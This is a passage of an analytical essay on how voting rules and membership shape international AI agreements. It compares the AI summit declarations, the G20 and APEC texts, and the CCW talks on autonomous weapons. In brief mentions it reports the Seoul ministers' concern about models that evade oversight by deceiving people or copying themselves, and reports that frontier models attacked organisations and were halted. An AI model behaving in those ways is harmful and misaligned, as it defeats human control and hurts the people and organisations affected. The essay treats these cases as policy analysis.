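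A follow-up study, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), used 101 students in groups of three or seven. The stakes were £20 for groups of three and £50 for groups of seven, and half the money disappeared after each failed round. The students played the game 15 times, each time with new partners. The table shows how many first-round proposals passed.

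| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Requiring unanimity made agreement less likely, but two-thirds of first proposals passed even when all seven members had to agree. Unanimity did not reduce agreement more in large groups than in small ones, although Miller and Vanberg had expected it to. The results come from only eight sessions. When Miller and Vanberg allowed for the possibility that students in the same session influenced each other, the effect of unanimity was significant only at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence.

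In these experiments, groups of three under majority rule passed proposals at nearly the same rate whether a failed round cost 10% of the money (87%) or half of it (88%). Guillaume Fréchette and colleagues, whom Miller and Vanberg cite, had earlier found more first-round failures when delay cost nothing. So some cost of failure seems to encourage agreement, but raising it further may not help much. Governments with more to lose could behave differently.

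The students' game differs from diplomacy because they were dividing money, so a proposer could always compensate a reluctant member with a larger share, and nobody objected on principle. In the 2014 experiment, they also voted anonymously from separate terminals, which removed most of the embarrassment of objecting alone. The experiments are therefore better evidence about hard bargaining than about how far a reluctant government will give way in public.

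In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rules. Groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and bad decisions did little harm, and they earned more under those rules. That supports Buchanan and Tullock, but states also have to get their decisions carried out, which the experimenter usually does for laboratory groups.

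### Agreements that nobody can enforce

A majority that outvotes a sovereign state cannot make it comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) use a model of this problem to explain why so many organisations require unanimity. The final version was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006.

One of their examples has two states and a joint action that works only if both take part. Each state gains 1 from the action, but loses 0.5 if it favours the action and 1.2 if it opposes it. If the two disagree and act anyway, the supporter ends up 0.5 better off and the opponent 0.2 worse off, a joint gain of 0.3. Since each will sometimes be the supporter and sometimes the opponent, both would benefit in the long run from a rule that they act whenever either wants to. But the opponent can refuse, and it will accept the loss of 0.2 only if the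 future cooperation it would forfeit by refusing is worth at least that much.

Suppose each state is equally likely to favour or oppose any future action, whatever the other state thinks. Acting whenever either state wants to is then worth an average of 0.2 per round to each, compared with 0.125 for acting only when both want to. The states can sustain the first rule if they value each coming round at least half as much as the current one. If they care less about the future, a state that opposes an action will refuse to take it, and unanimity is the best rule they can sustain. Unanimity needs no enforcement, because no state has to do something it opposes.

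Maggi and Morelli prove a general version of this for any number of states. They also find that a compromise between the best majority rule and unanimity, such as requiring 90% support, does not solve the problem, because an outvoted state saves just as much by refusing to comply whether it lost narrowly or heavily. Payments to outvoted states help, but if governments care little enough about the future, unanimity remains the best rule that will last.

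In their model, majority rule is more likely to work in organisations whose members have stable governments, make decisions together often and tend to agree. Unanimity suits high-stakes issues, and an organisation may sensibly require it for those while deciding technical matters by majority. The European Union does roughly this, requiring unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members. Unanimity seems to suit most AI safety forums, because they meet rarely, their members' governments change, and the disputed questions concern national security and very large industries.

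The explanation is persuasive for commitments, such as a promise to test models before release, but less so for statements of opinion. If a majority of governments declare that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a dissenting government does not have to do anything, so there is nothing to enforce. The model also depends on states choosing the voting rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on, and several governments already know this about AI. The United States has good reason to expect that a majority would outvote it on binding rules, and would oppose majority voting even if such voting were enforceable.

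### Does a wider membership mean a shallower text?

If the least willing member sets the ceiling, an obvious remedy is to leave that member out. In the five-state example, excluding A raises the ceiling from 2 to 8. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) developed this idea in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, arguing that states should build international institutions by starting with a small group committed to deep cooperation and admitting others as they become more willing.

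Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses the example of eleven states voting on a common pollution limit to illustrate the argument that wider membership weakens agreements. If all eleven join, they settle on the limit preferred by the sixth most committed state. If only the five most committed join, they settle on the much stricter limit preferred by the third. But Gilligan argues that this result depends on every member having to accept the same limit. Many agreements do not require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission levels for different countries.

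His own model lets each state have its own limit, and in one example, including a reluctant state leads the others to make deeper cuts. Without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2. If all five negotiate, the fifth cuts its pollution to 1.34, the state that proposes the treaty cuts to 0.51, and the other three cut to 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, it still emits 2, and the four cut less because they have less to gain from a deal without it. The total is then about 3.5.

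Gilligan acknowledges that his model assumes the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it. Without that condition, the fifth state would do better to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. Real treaties seldom require every relevant state to ratify, so his model probably understates the temptation to free-ride.

The evidence on actual agreements is mixed, and much of it comes from trade. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce and Eldredge) argues that the WTO and its predecessor did less to promote trade between members as their membership grew. But a conference version of the paper cites earlier research in which agreements with wider membership tended to be deeper on paper when they were created. *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* (Chacha and Nussipov) predicts nearly the reverse, that the trade-off appears in groups' initial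 agreements but not in later ones. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) argues that the idea of a trade-off is too simple, because depth has several dimensions. For example, an agreement can be very specific and still have no means of enforcement.

Joint statements on AI usually have one wording for every signatory, so they fit the assumption behind the trade-off fairly well. Drafters could change that by asking more of some states than of others. Stricter duties would most naturally fall on the few countries whose companies build frontier models, but these include the United States, which has been among the least willing to accept binding rules. Asking less of the United States would leave much of the risk outside the stricter duties. It could still be worth doing, because in Gilligan's example a modest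 cut by the largest polluter achieved more than a treaty without it. But the modest commitment would have to change what the country would have done anyway.

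## What the AI summits and the G20 agreed on safety

The AI summits offer a way to test whether wider membership leads to shallower texts. Their texts address similar topics, but the number of countries backing each one ranges from 10 to about 90. The table compares five summit texts with the package that G20 ministers agreed in September 2026.

| Text | Signatories | US, UK and China | Catastrophic harm | Risk thresholds | Testing | Binding rules |
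|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | All three | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | Developers responsible for safety, including through testing | None |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US and UK | Only a "broad range of risks" | None | Support for safety institutes and links between them | None |
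| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US and UK | "Severe risks", with examples | Plan to identify them, with proposals before Paris | "Credible external evaluations" and joint guidelines | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries on the day, more later | China | Not a listed priority | Not a listed priority | Not a listed priority | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | All three | Absent | Absent | Shared "tools, benchmarks and best practices" | None; voluntary measures |
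| G20 ministers' texts, September 2026 | G20 ministers who attended | All three | Absent | Absent | Trials to speed up commercial use | None; existing rules preferred to new ones |

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley, New Delhi and G20 texts. None of these contains a risk threshold or a binding rule, and only the Bletchley text mentions catastrophic harm. The most specific safety language is in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not join.

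The summit texts are opt-in declarations, so they show what each government was willing to sign. Of the texts in the table, only the G20 package needed consensus, so it is the only one a participating member could have blocked.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people wanted.

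The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm was a definite statement about a serious risk, and both the United States and China signed it. But this is weak evidence that rivals can agree on a text that takes a position on a contested question, because the two governments may not have disagreed about this risk in 2023. The sentence requires no action, and its only softening word is "potential". A government that rejected the idea would probably have insisted on more qualifications.

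Most of the cautious wording is in the passages on what governments should do. The declaration uses the word "appropriate" nine times. The signatories resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and to develop policies while recognising that their approaches might differ. They were firmer about companies, which they said have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of powerful systems.

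*Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a separate chair's statement from the summit's second day, covered cooperation on testing. According to the statement, the leaders of ten countries and the EU recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. Ten AI companies joined them, but China did not. The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

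Ministers issued the most demanding text of the series on the second day in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces it alongside the leaders' texts. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards. They also recognised that governments had a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of such models.

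China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, MLex (2024) reported. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 25 signed the ministers' statement, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Brazil, China and Ireland did not, though the EU signed. The more demanding text therefore lost the support of few countries, but one of them was China, which matters far more to the control of frontier models than most of the countries that signed.

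The Seoul ministers' statement is the only text in the table with a plan for thresholds, and China, one of the two leading AI powers, did not sign it. This does not show that China objected to thresholds or outside evaluations, since governments also decline to sign texts because of who is running the meeting or who else is signing.

### Two refusals in Paris

France and India co-chaired the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. The title of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reflects the change in emphasis. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the statement's priorities, which include avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work and making AI environmentally sustainable. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in a call for AI that is "open, inclusive,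 transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The priorities do not include the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris.

The organisers had largely settled the text of the Paris summit's statement before the leaders arrived. EU governments approved it as a non-binding instrument in a written vote that closed on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). On 11 February, 58 countries, including China, signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The Law Gazette later counted 60 national governments as signatories.

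The British government gave its reasons for not signing the declaration in nearly the same words for months. In a letter that July to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the United Kingdom "agreed with much of" the declaration, but that it "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street also said that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

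The American government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported, but Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit left little doubt about its outlook. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and put pro-growth policies ahead of safety, according to BusinessCloud. He also argued that relying on cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. But China's signature alone cannot have kept the United States from signing, because the United States signed alongside China a year later.

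The two governments gave opposite reasons for refusing. The British wanted more on governance and security, and the Americans wanted less that might lead to regulation. If those were their real reasons, they would sit at opposite ends of the five-state model's single scale, and a revision that won over one would have pushed the other further away. Because the declaration was opt-in, the hosts could keep their text and leave both of them out.

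The British explanation is hard to accept in full. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Then, in February 2026, the United Kingdom signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no more on national security than the earlier statement and creates no mechanisms for global governance. Either British priorities had changed, or the stated reasons were incomplete. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington and said the decision was "about our own national interest."

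### How India collected its signatures

Observers expected the New Delhi declaration on Friday 20 February 2026, but it came out late on Saturday. The Indian government said it had waited a day to get as many signatories as possible, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had told reporters on Friday that there was "huge consensus on the declaration, we are just trying to maximize the number" (Common Dreams, 2026). He hoped for more than 80 signatories.

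The draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February supports his account. It differs from the final version only in small corrections, such as "work to fostering" becoming "work to foster". The extra day therefore added signatories but did not change the substance. Any concessions to reluctant governments must have come before 10 February.

The United States signed the summit's main text, even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit on the Friday, "we totally reject global governance of AI." He said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". Common Dreams took this to mean that the United States would not sign, a reasonable guess after Paris. Before signing the main text, the United States signed a separate declaration with India on the day of the speech, in which the two countries promised an approach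 to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

Kratsios could reject global governance and still sign because the declaration contains almost no global governance. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the participants promise to develop a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and they create no body with authority over anyone. Signing therefore did not mean that the United States had softened its position since Paris.

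The declaration has a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", where a reader would expect it to address safety. The signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that encourage innovation. They also recognise a "voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools and guidance. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear anywhere in the declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times.

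### What the G20 ministers agreed

The G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. The wording of the resulting Carolina Principles is milder than the call to avoid new AI regulators that American officials had wanted and that news reports, including Eastland's, described.

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) contain no sentence against new regulatory bodies. The ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". The EU can accept that and keep its AI legislation by arguing that advanced AI raises such considerations. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) adds that the principles favour rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical ones, but that distinction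 is not in the principles. It came from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who spoke at the meeting.

Even so, the principles are closer to the American position on regulation. The ministers ask governments to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they regulate, and to prefer existing law where possible. They don't ask governments to consider the harm of adopting a dangerous system too early, although they do mention risk management and ask for secure and trustworthy technology.

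The principles refer to "emerging technologies" but never mention AI by name. AI appears in companion texts. In the AI Prosperity Objectives, the G20 (2026) ministers promised to promote training and AI literacy. Their longer ministerial statement covers public services, copyright, technical standards and supply chains. It uses the word "safety" once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data on products in different markets. The ministers acknowledged the G20's earlier AI principles, whereas the leaders in Johannesburg had reaffirmed them ten months before.

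"Testing" also changed meaning between Bletchley and Chapel Hill. At Bletchley it meant checking whether a powerful model was dangerous. The G20 ministers want "real-world testing environments" to show whether a product is feasible and performs well, and to speed up its approval. These environments include regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a company is exempt from some rules. A sandbox might incidentally reveal a safety problem.

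The ministers had plenty of reason to discuss frontier safety. Models made by OpenAI and Anthropic had recently attacked organisations, and the American government had temporarily halted two Anthropic models in June on safety grounds, according to InfoCom, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. At the meeting, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight. None of this appeared in the agreed texts. The United States had thus acted on safety at home while sponsoring an international text that barely addressed it.

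It is also not certain how many members agreed. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS (2026). The G20 has 21 members, including the EU and the African Union, and Trump had already said he would not invite South Africa to that year's leaders' summit. The texts are written on behalf of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". The UK government's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) uses a similar phrase, and neither wording settles whether South Africa took part. If it did not, the consensus covered only the members the host had admitted.

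### Shenzhen and Miami

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose 21 member economies include the United States, China and Russia, is another consensus forum. China hosted APEC's 2026 leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. On 16 November, three days before the leaders adopted a text, China proposed a statement promoting wider use of AI and addressing the risks of unsafe development. El Balad's *"أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026) reported the proposal.

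The leaders' text is vaguer. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that AI was a major point of contention between China and the United States, and that the leaders merely praised APEC's efforts to advance the discussion. Profile's *Декларация саммита АТЭС не упоминает украинский конфликт и ситуацию вокруг Ирана* (2026) reports that they also backed an APEC initiative on AI for 2026 to 2030 and mentioned data leaks, online fraud and the illegal use of AI. These risks come more from criminals than from the technology itself. A separate statement on AI and employment may contain some of China's proposals.

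The APEC text also has a modest title, "Outlook", where leaders usually issue a declaration. El Balad's *قادة «أبك» يعتمدون «رؤية شنتشن 2026» بدلا من إعلانهم المشترك المعتاد* (2026) quotes a source who attributes the word to China without explaining the choice. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes the text more favorably, as a roadmap that includes AI governance, but also notes that APEC's framework is voluntary and non-binding.

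Economic forums hosted by the United States and China produced consensus texts within 12 weeks of each other, and neither main text deals with frontier risks. That makes the omission harder to blame on one host's agenda. It fits the prediction that consensus weakens a text most on the questions that divide its members, but two texts from forums where safety was never the main business are not enough to show that the prediction is right.

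The G20 leaders were due to adopt the Carolina Principles formally at their Miami summit in December. On 4 December their declaration was still under negotiation, and the Russian ambassador Berdyev said there were disagreements over some sections, according to RIA Novosti. He was referring to the whole declaration, so his remark is not evidence of a dispute over AI. Sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) said the United States had by then narrowed the agenda.

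### Four ways to draft around a dispute

In these texts, drafters repeatedly use four methods to get governments that disagree to accept a sentence. The methods differ in how much they leave for later negotiators to use.

Ambiguous terms let each government attach its own meaning to the same words. The New Delhi signatories want AI to be "secure, trustworthy and robust". "Secure" could mean hard to hack, harmless to national security, or safe in the broad sense used at Bletchley. Journalists read a lot into the word within a day or two, and governments can do the same. The Brussels Times misquoted the phrase as "safe, trustworthy, and robust". AFP wrote that the declaration struck a cautious tone on risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to new pathogens, although the declaration mentions none of these.

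In the G20 statement, ministers encourage members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models". In the same week, according to Eastland, an account linked to Chinese state television had accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for denying China its best models. China can cite the ministers' phrase when it asks for access, and the United States can cite it when it promotes its own models abroad. The United States can also say that any model it withholds would not be secure in Chinese hands.

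Qualifiers such as "voluntary" in New Delhi and "as appropriate" at Bletchley keep a subject in the text but remove the obligation. Both sides of an argument use them. "Voluntary" let the United States avoid promising to regulate in New Delhi, and "where appropriate" lets the EU avoid promising to rely on existing regulators in the Carolina Principles. A qualifier can be less damaging than it looks, because the subject stays on the record and a later text can drop the qualifier.

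Deferral leaves the dispute to a later meeting. The Seoul ministers planned to work on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Even if that work had gone to plan, it would have produced only proposals, which governments could have rejected. Deferral also depends on the next host, who may have other priorities, as France did. The Bletchley signatories had left further action partly to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later summit in the series had "safety" in its name, as a Bloomberg columnist pointed out in Mint.

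Omission is the simplest technique and the hardest to notice, because readers can see it only by comparing texts. Bletchley's phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" does not appear in the Seoul, New Delhi or G20 texts. Seoul's ministers replaced it with "severe risks" and gave examples, which arguably made the wording more precise. The New Delhi text omits the subject. The G20 ministers wrote of "protecting our peoples from risks" without naming any. Omission leaves later negotiators no wording in that text to build on, so they have to reintroduce the subject over the same objections.

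A sentence from New Delhi combines these techniques: "Deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important." It uses an ambiguous noun, a qualifier and an implied promise of later study, so almost any government could sign it.

### Empty texts or a shared basis

Critics of the New Delhi declaration say that India secured its long list of signatories by removing anything a government might refuse. Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute in New York, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She cited the American signature as part of her evidence, arguing that because the United States had refused to sign in Paris, a text it would now sign must be one that the AI industry approved of. The columnist in Mint wrote that dozens of countries could sign such language "without changing a thing".

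Kak is probably right about this declaration. Its wording is far weaker than Bletchley's, and the United States signed it without giving up its opposition to global governance. But her reasoning would not hold as a general rule, because the United States, under a different president, signed the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts, including the passages on thresholds and on models that evade human oversight. An American signature therefore suggests weak language only under a government that dislikes strong language, and a later administration might accept stronger wording.

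TechRepublic makes a similar criticism of the G20 texts, calling the agreement a "fragile strategic detente" and arguing that the United States and China both gain from keeping outside restrictions low. It offers no direct evidence of Chinese motives, but the texts are consistent with its reading. "Empty" describes the G20 texts less well than it describes New Delhi's. They contain little on frontier safety, but they do state a preference for existing rules and rapid adoption, which governments that oppose new AI laws will be able to quote.

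Defenders reply that a modest text signed by the right countries is worth more than a strong one they won't sign. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the result a diplomatic victory for India. Lutnick called the G20 agreement "a historic moment of unity". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, offers a more persuasive defence, since hosts and sponsors can be expected to praise their own work. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential", and that the most important thing was that there were any at all. He wanted governments to build binding commitments on them.

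Russell's argument depends on whether governments build on such texts. They did after Bletchley, when the Seoul ministers turned a general concern about catastrophic harm into named risks and a plan for thresholds. But they did so without China, and the two later summits did not develop the plan. There is less evidence that governments have built on the New Delhi declaration. The G20 texts, issued six months later by many of the same governments, do not refer to it. The next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, will be a better test because it belongs to the same series.

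The evidence so far supports the critics on wording but does not settle the defenders' main claim. The summit statements got weaker as more countries signed, but that does not prove that the growth caused the weakening. The American government changed between Seoul and Paris, and each host brought its own interests. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including both leading AI powers, signed a stronger statement than the Seoul leaders' declaration, which had only ten signatories. Existing agreement among the major powers seems to have mattered more than the number of countries asked to sign.

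## How single objections shaped the talks on autonomous weapons

Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a text by objecting, whereas a government that disliked an AI summit's statement could leave its name off and let the others go ahead. The parties have argued since 2014 about whether autonomous weapons need new law, so the CCW is a better test of the consensus rule than the G20 or APEC, where AI was one subject among many.

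### From the first talks to the 2023 mandate

The talks began as informal meetings of experts. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, through the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Review conferences take place about every five years and decide what the parties will work on next.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. According to a working paper published by the UN (2022), these principles and later texts agree that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that states should not develop or use weapons that cannot comply with it. The group's more detailed 2023 report said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should train operators properly, according to Digital Watch's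 *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

Those statements are fairly definite, and no party blocked them. Governments could read them as applications of law they had already accepted. Agreement has been much harder to reach when a text would create a new obligation or start a process that might lead to one.

The group failed to agree on a full report for the Sixth Review Conference in 2021. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that delegations, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of the draft. The group's Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had to turn the draft into a chair's summary. In the same month as the conference, the United States rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The conference did not open negotiations. It gave the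 experts ten days of meetings in 2022 and left the choice of their chair to a silence procedure, according to a UN report (2022).

Neither India nor Cuba is a major power in the sense used here. Cuba has long supported a ban, while India has resisted new law. A compromise draft can therefore fail under consensus because it is too strong for one member and too weak for another.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate, whose central task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The full text, reproduced in the UN's *Final report* (2025), adds "without prejudging its nature", so supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft of one, and opponents could treat them as material for a code of conduct. In a later resolution, the General Assembly asked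 the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly).

### Objecting to the meeting itself

In the CCW, a party can object to the agenda, the rules of procedure, or who may speak, as well as to the substance of a text. All of these decisions need consensus, so a procedural objection can hold up all the business that follows. Procedural objections are also easier to make, because the objector does not have to say anything about weapons.

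Russia has repeatedly raised such objections, usually over observers, the campaign groups and other outsiders who attend meetings but have no say in decisions. Its objections pushed the parties' annual meeting into informal mode in 2023 and again in 2024. Delegates in informal mode talk without the formal rules of procedure and have to return to a formal session to decide anything. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, writes that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted what observers could do. The dispute also took up meeting time. According to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024), Russia had taken the floor six times on the point and Belarus twice, and 14 other delegations had spoken, before the meeting went informal.

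Russia argues that restrictions on observers save time. A working paper of November 2025 in the records of the UN (2025), issued only in Russian and probably submitted by Russia, sets out terms for observers at a related meeting. They could submit papers and speak once each, informally, after the states had discussed every substantive item. The paper's stated aim is to help states get through their agenda in the limited time available. Many official bodies restrict outside speakers in some way, so the terms are not absurd. But a dispute that takes up the opening session doesn't save time, and campaigners who speak only after governments have finished are unlikely to influence them.

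Procedural blocking reliably uses up time and moves discussion off the record, but it does not always prevent a substantive decision. The 2023 meeting adopted the experts' new mandate despite the dispute.

The parties had scheduled their next annual meeting for 12 to 14 November 2025, but it lasted 31 minutes. Its president, Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, had accepted the nomination on the understanding that the meeting would be short, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for the next year's meetings. They evidently reached consensus quickly because they left out everything that members might dispute.

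### The experts' report of September 2026

By August 2026 the group had a draft report with a 22-paragraph set of elements. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was fairly satisfied with it, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) commended the elements for reflecting areas where governments' views had converged. Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half its membership.

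The chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Tom Berendsen, foreign minister of the Netherlands, which chaired the group, called the adoption "an important step", according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

But the last session had weakened the text. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The report was not binding, but the two countries probably wanted the requirement removed because the review conference would start from this text. A reluctant member in the five-state model only has to refuse the final draft, but in a negotiation with several stages it does better to amend early drafts,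 when fewer ministers and journalists are watching.

### What governments wanted in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several proposals for what should follow the experts' report. Seven states led by Brazil wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The most detailed account of the drafts is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, which supports a treaty. Løvold writes that about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline, while a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.

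The United States wanted a five-year timetable, but sources differ on what it covered. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes the five years as the length of any negotiations, while Bot Mutiny describes them as the time needed to work out a mandate. Either way, the American timetable was much slower than the majority's, and the United States did not want the result to be binding. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, replied that governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

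Russia opposed negotiations of any kind. Bot Mutiny reports that China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. That would be a significant position for China, but the consensus rule makes it hard to know how much weight to give it, because a government can safely welcome a text that it expects another to block. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, evidently suspected something like this. When a diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, Meyer said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others stood behind Russia, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

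Reports on the large European states are confusing. Bot Mutiny lists European and NATO countries among those willing to accept a protocol, then says that Britain, France and Germany resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France's position may explain part of this. Head Topics says that France was seeking support for a hybrid of binding and non-binding provisions, which a reporter could fairly describe as either accepting a new law or resisting one.

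France and Germany had also been among the 44 sponsors of the UN's *Working paper* (2025), a joint paper on the experts' work. Peru was another sponsor, so it probably belongs with the majority, although sponsoring the paper did not mean endorsing every later proposal. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the 2026 conference, was one of the five countries that submitted the paper. Britain, China, Russia and the United States did not sponsor it.

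### The objectors' reasons

The US State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that a treaty would hamper legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology, and only in the countries that complied, while doing nothing about dangerous algorithms outside weapons. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the experts, cites one of the guiding principles of 2019 to argue that the technology can help armies obey humanitarian law. For example, a weapon could recognise a bus full of civilians and break off its attack.

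Some governments in Geneva argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and Russia said the same in earlier sessions. Bot Mutiny found that the Guardian's report included no Russian reply to the accusation of stalling, so the public accounts of the last week come mostly from Russia's opponents.

The worry that some countries will cheat applies to every arms treaty, including the CCW protocols that the United States has joined, but it may be stronger for autonomous weapons. An inspector can find a landmine, but the difference between a drone that asks its operator for permission and one that doesn't may be a setting in its software. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could be verified, but a weaker reason to refuse to discuss one, since negotiators would have to take up verification anyway.

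The argument that autonomous weapons can save lives works less well against the ICRC's proposal than against a broad ban, because the ICRC would ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. Those restricted but still legal could include systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

Whether existing law is enough depends on what it requires of the person in charge. If it already obliges someone to check each target that an AI system identifies, a sentence saying so should place no new burden on the United States and Russia, yet they had it removed in September. An objector could answer that the law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians but lets them choose whether a person or a machine makes the check. That position is coherent, but it means that existing law doesn't settle whether a person must check each target, which is the question that most worries the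 majority.

A state may block a treaty even though it does not have to join. One likely reason is that a protocol would put pressure on countries outside it, especially if their allies joined. A text that claimed to "codify" existing law could be even less welcome, because it would imply that its rules already applied to everyone.

### Five days and a night

On the first morning, Russia objected to observers, including the European Union, taking part in the debate, and blocked the agenda. The states then met informally behind closed doors for much of the week. On Thursday the Russian delegation demanded changes to passages of the draft report that were unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics. These were formally objections to substance, but they used up time, as the dispute over observers had.

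Bot Mutiny reports that Egyptian delegates shouted at the president on the last day because the negotiations had excluded several countries that are not parties.

The table follows the main proposal through the week, mostly in the wording that Løvold records.
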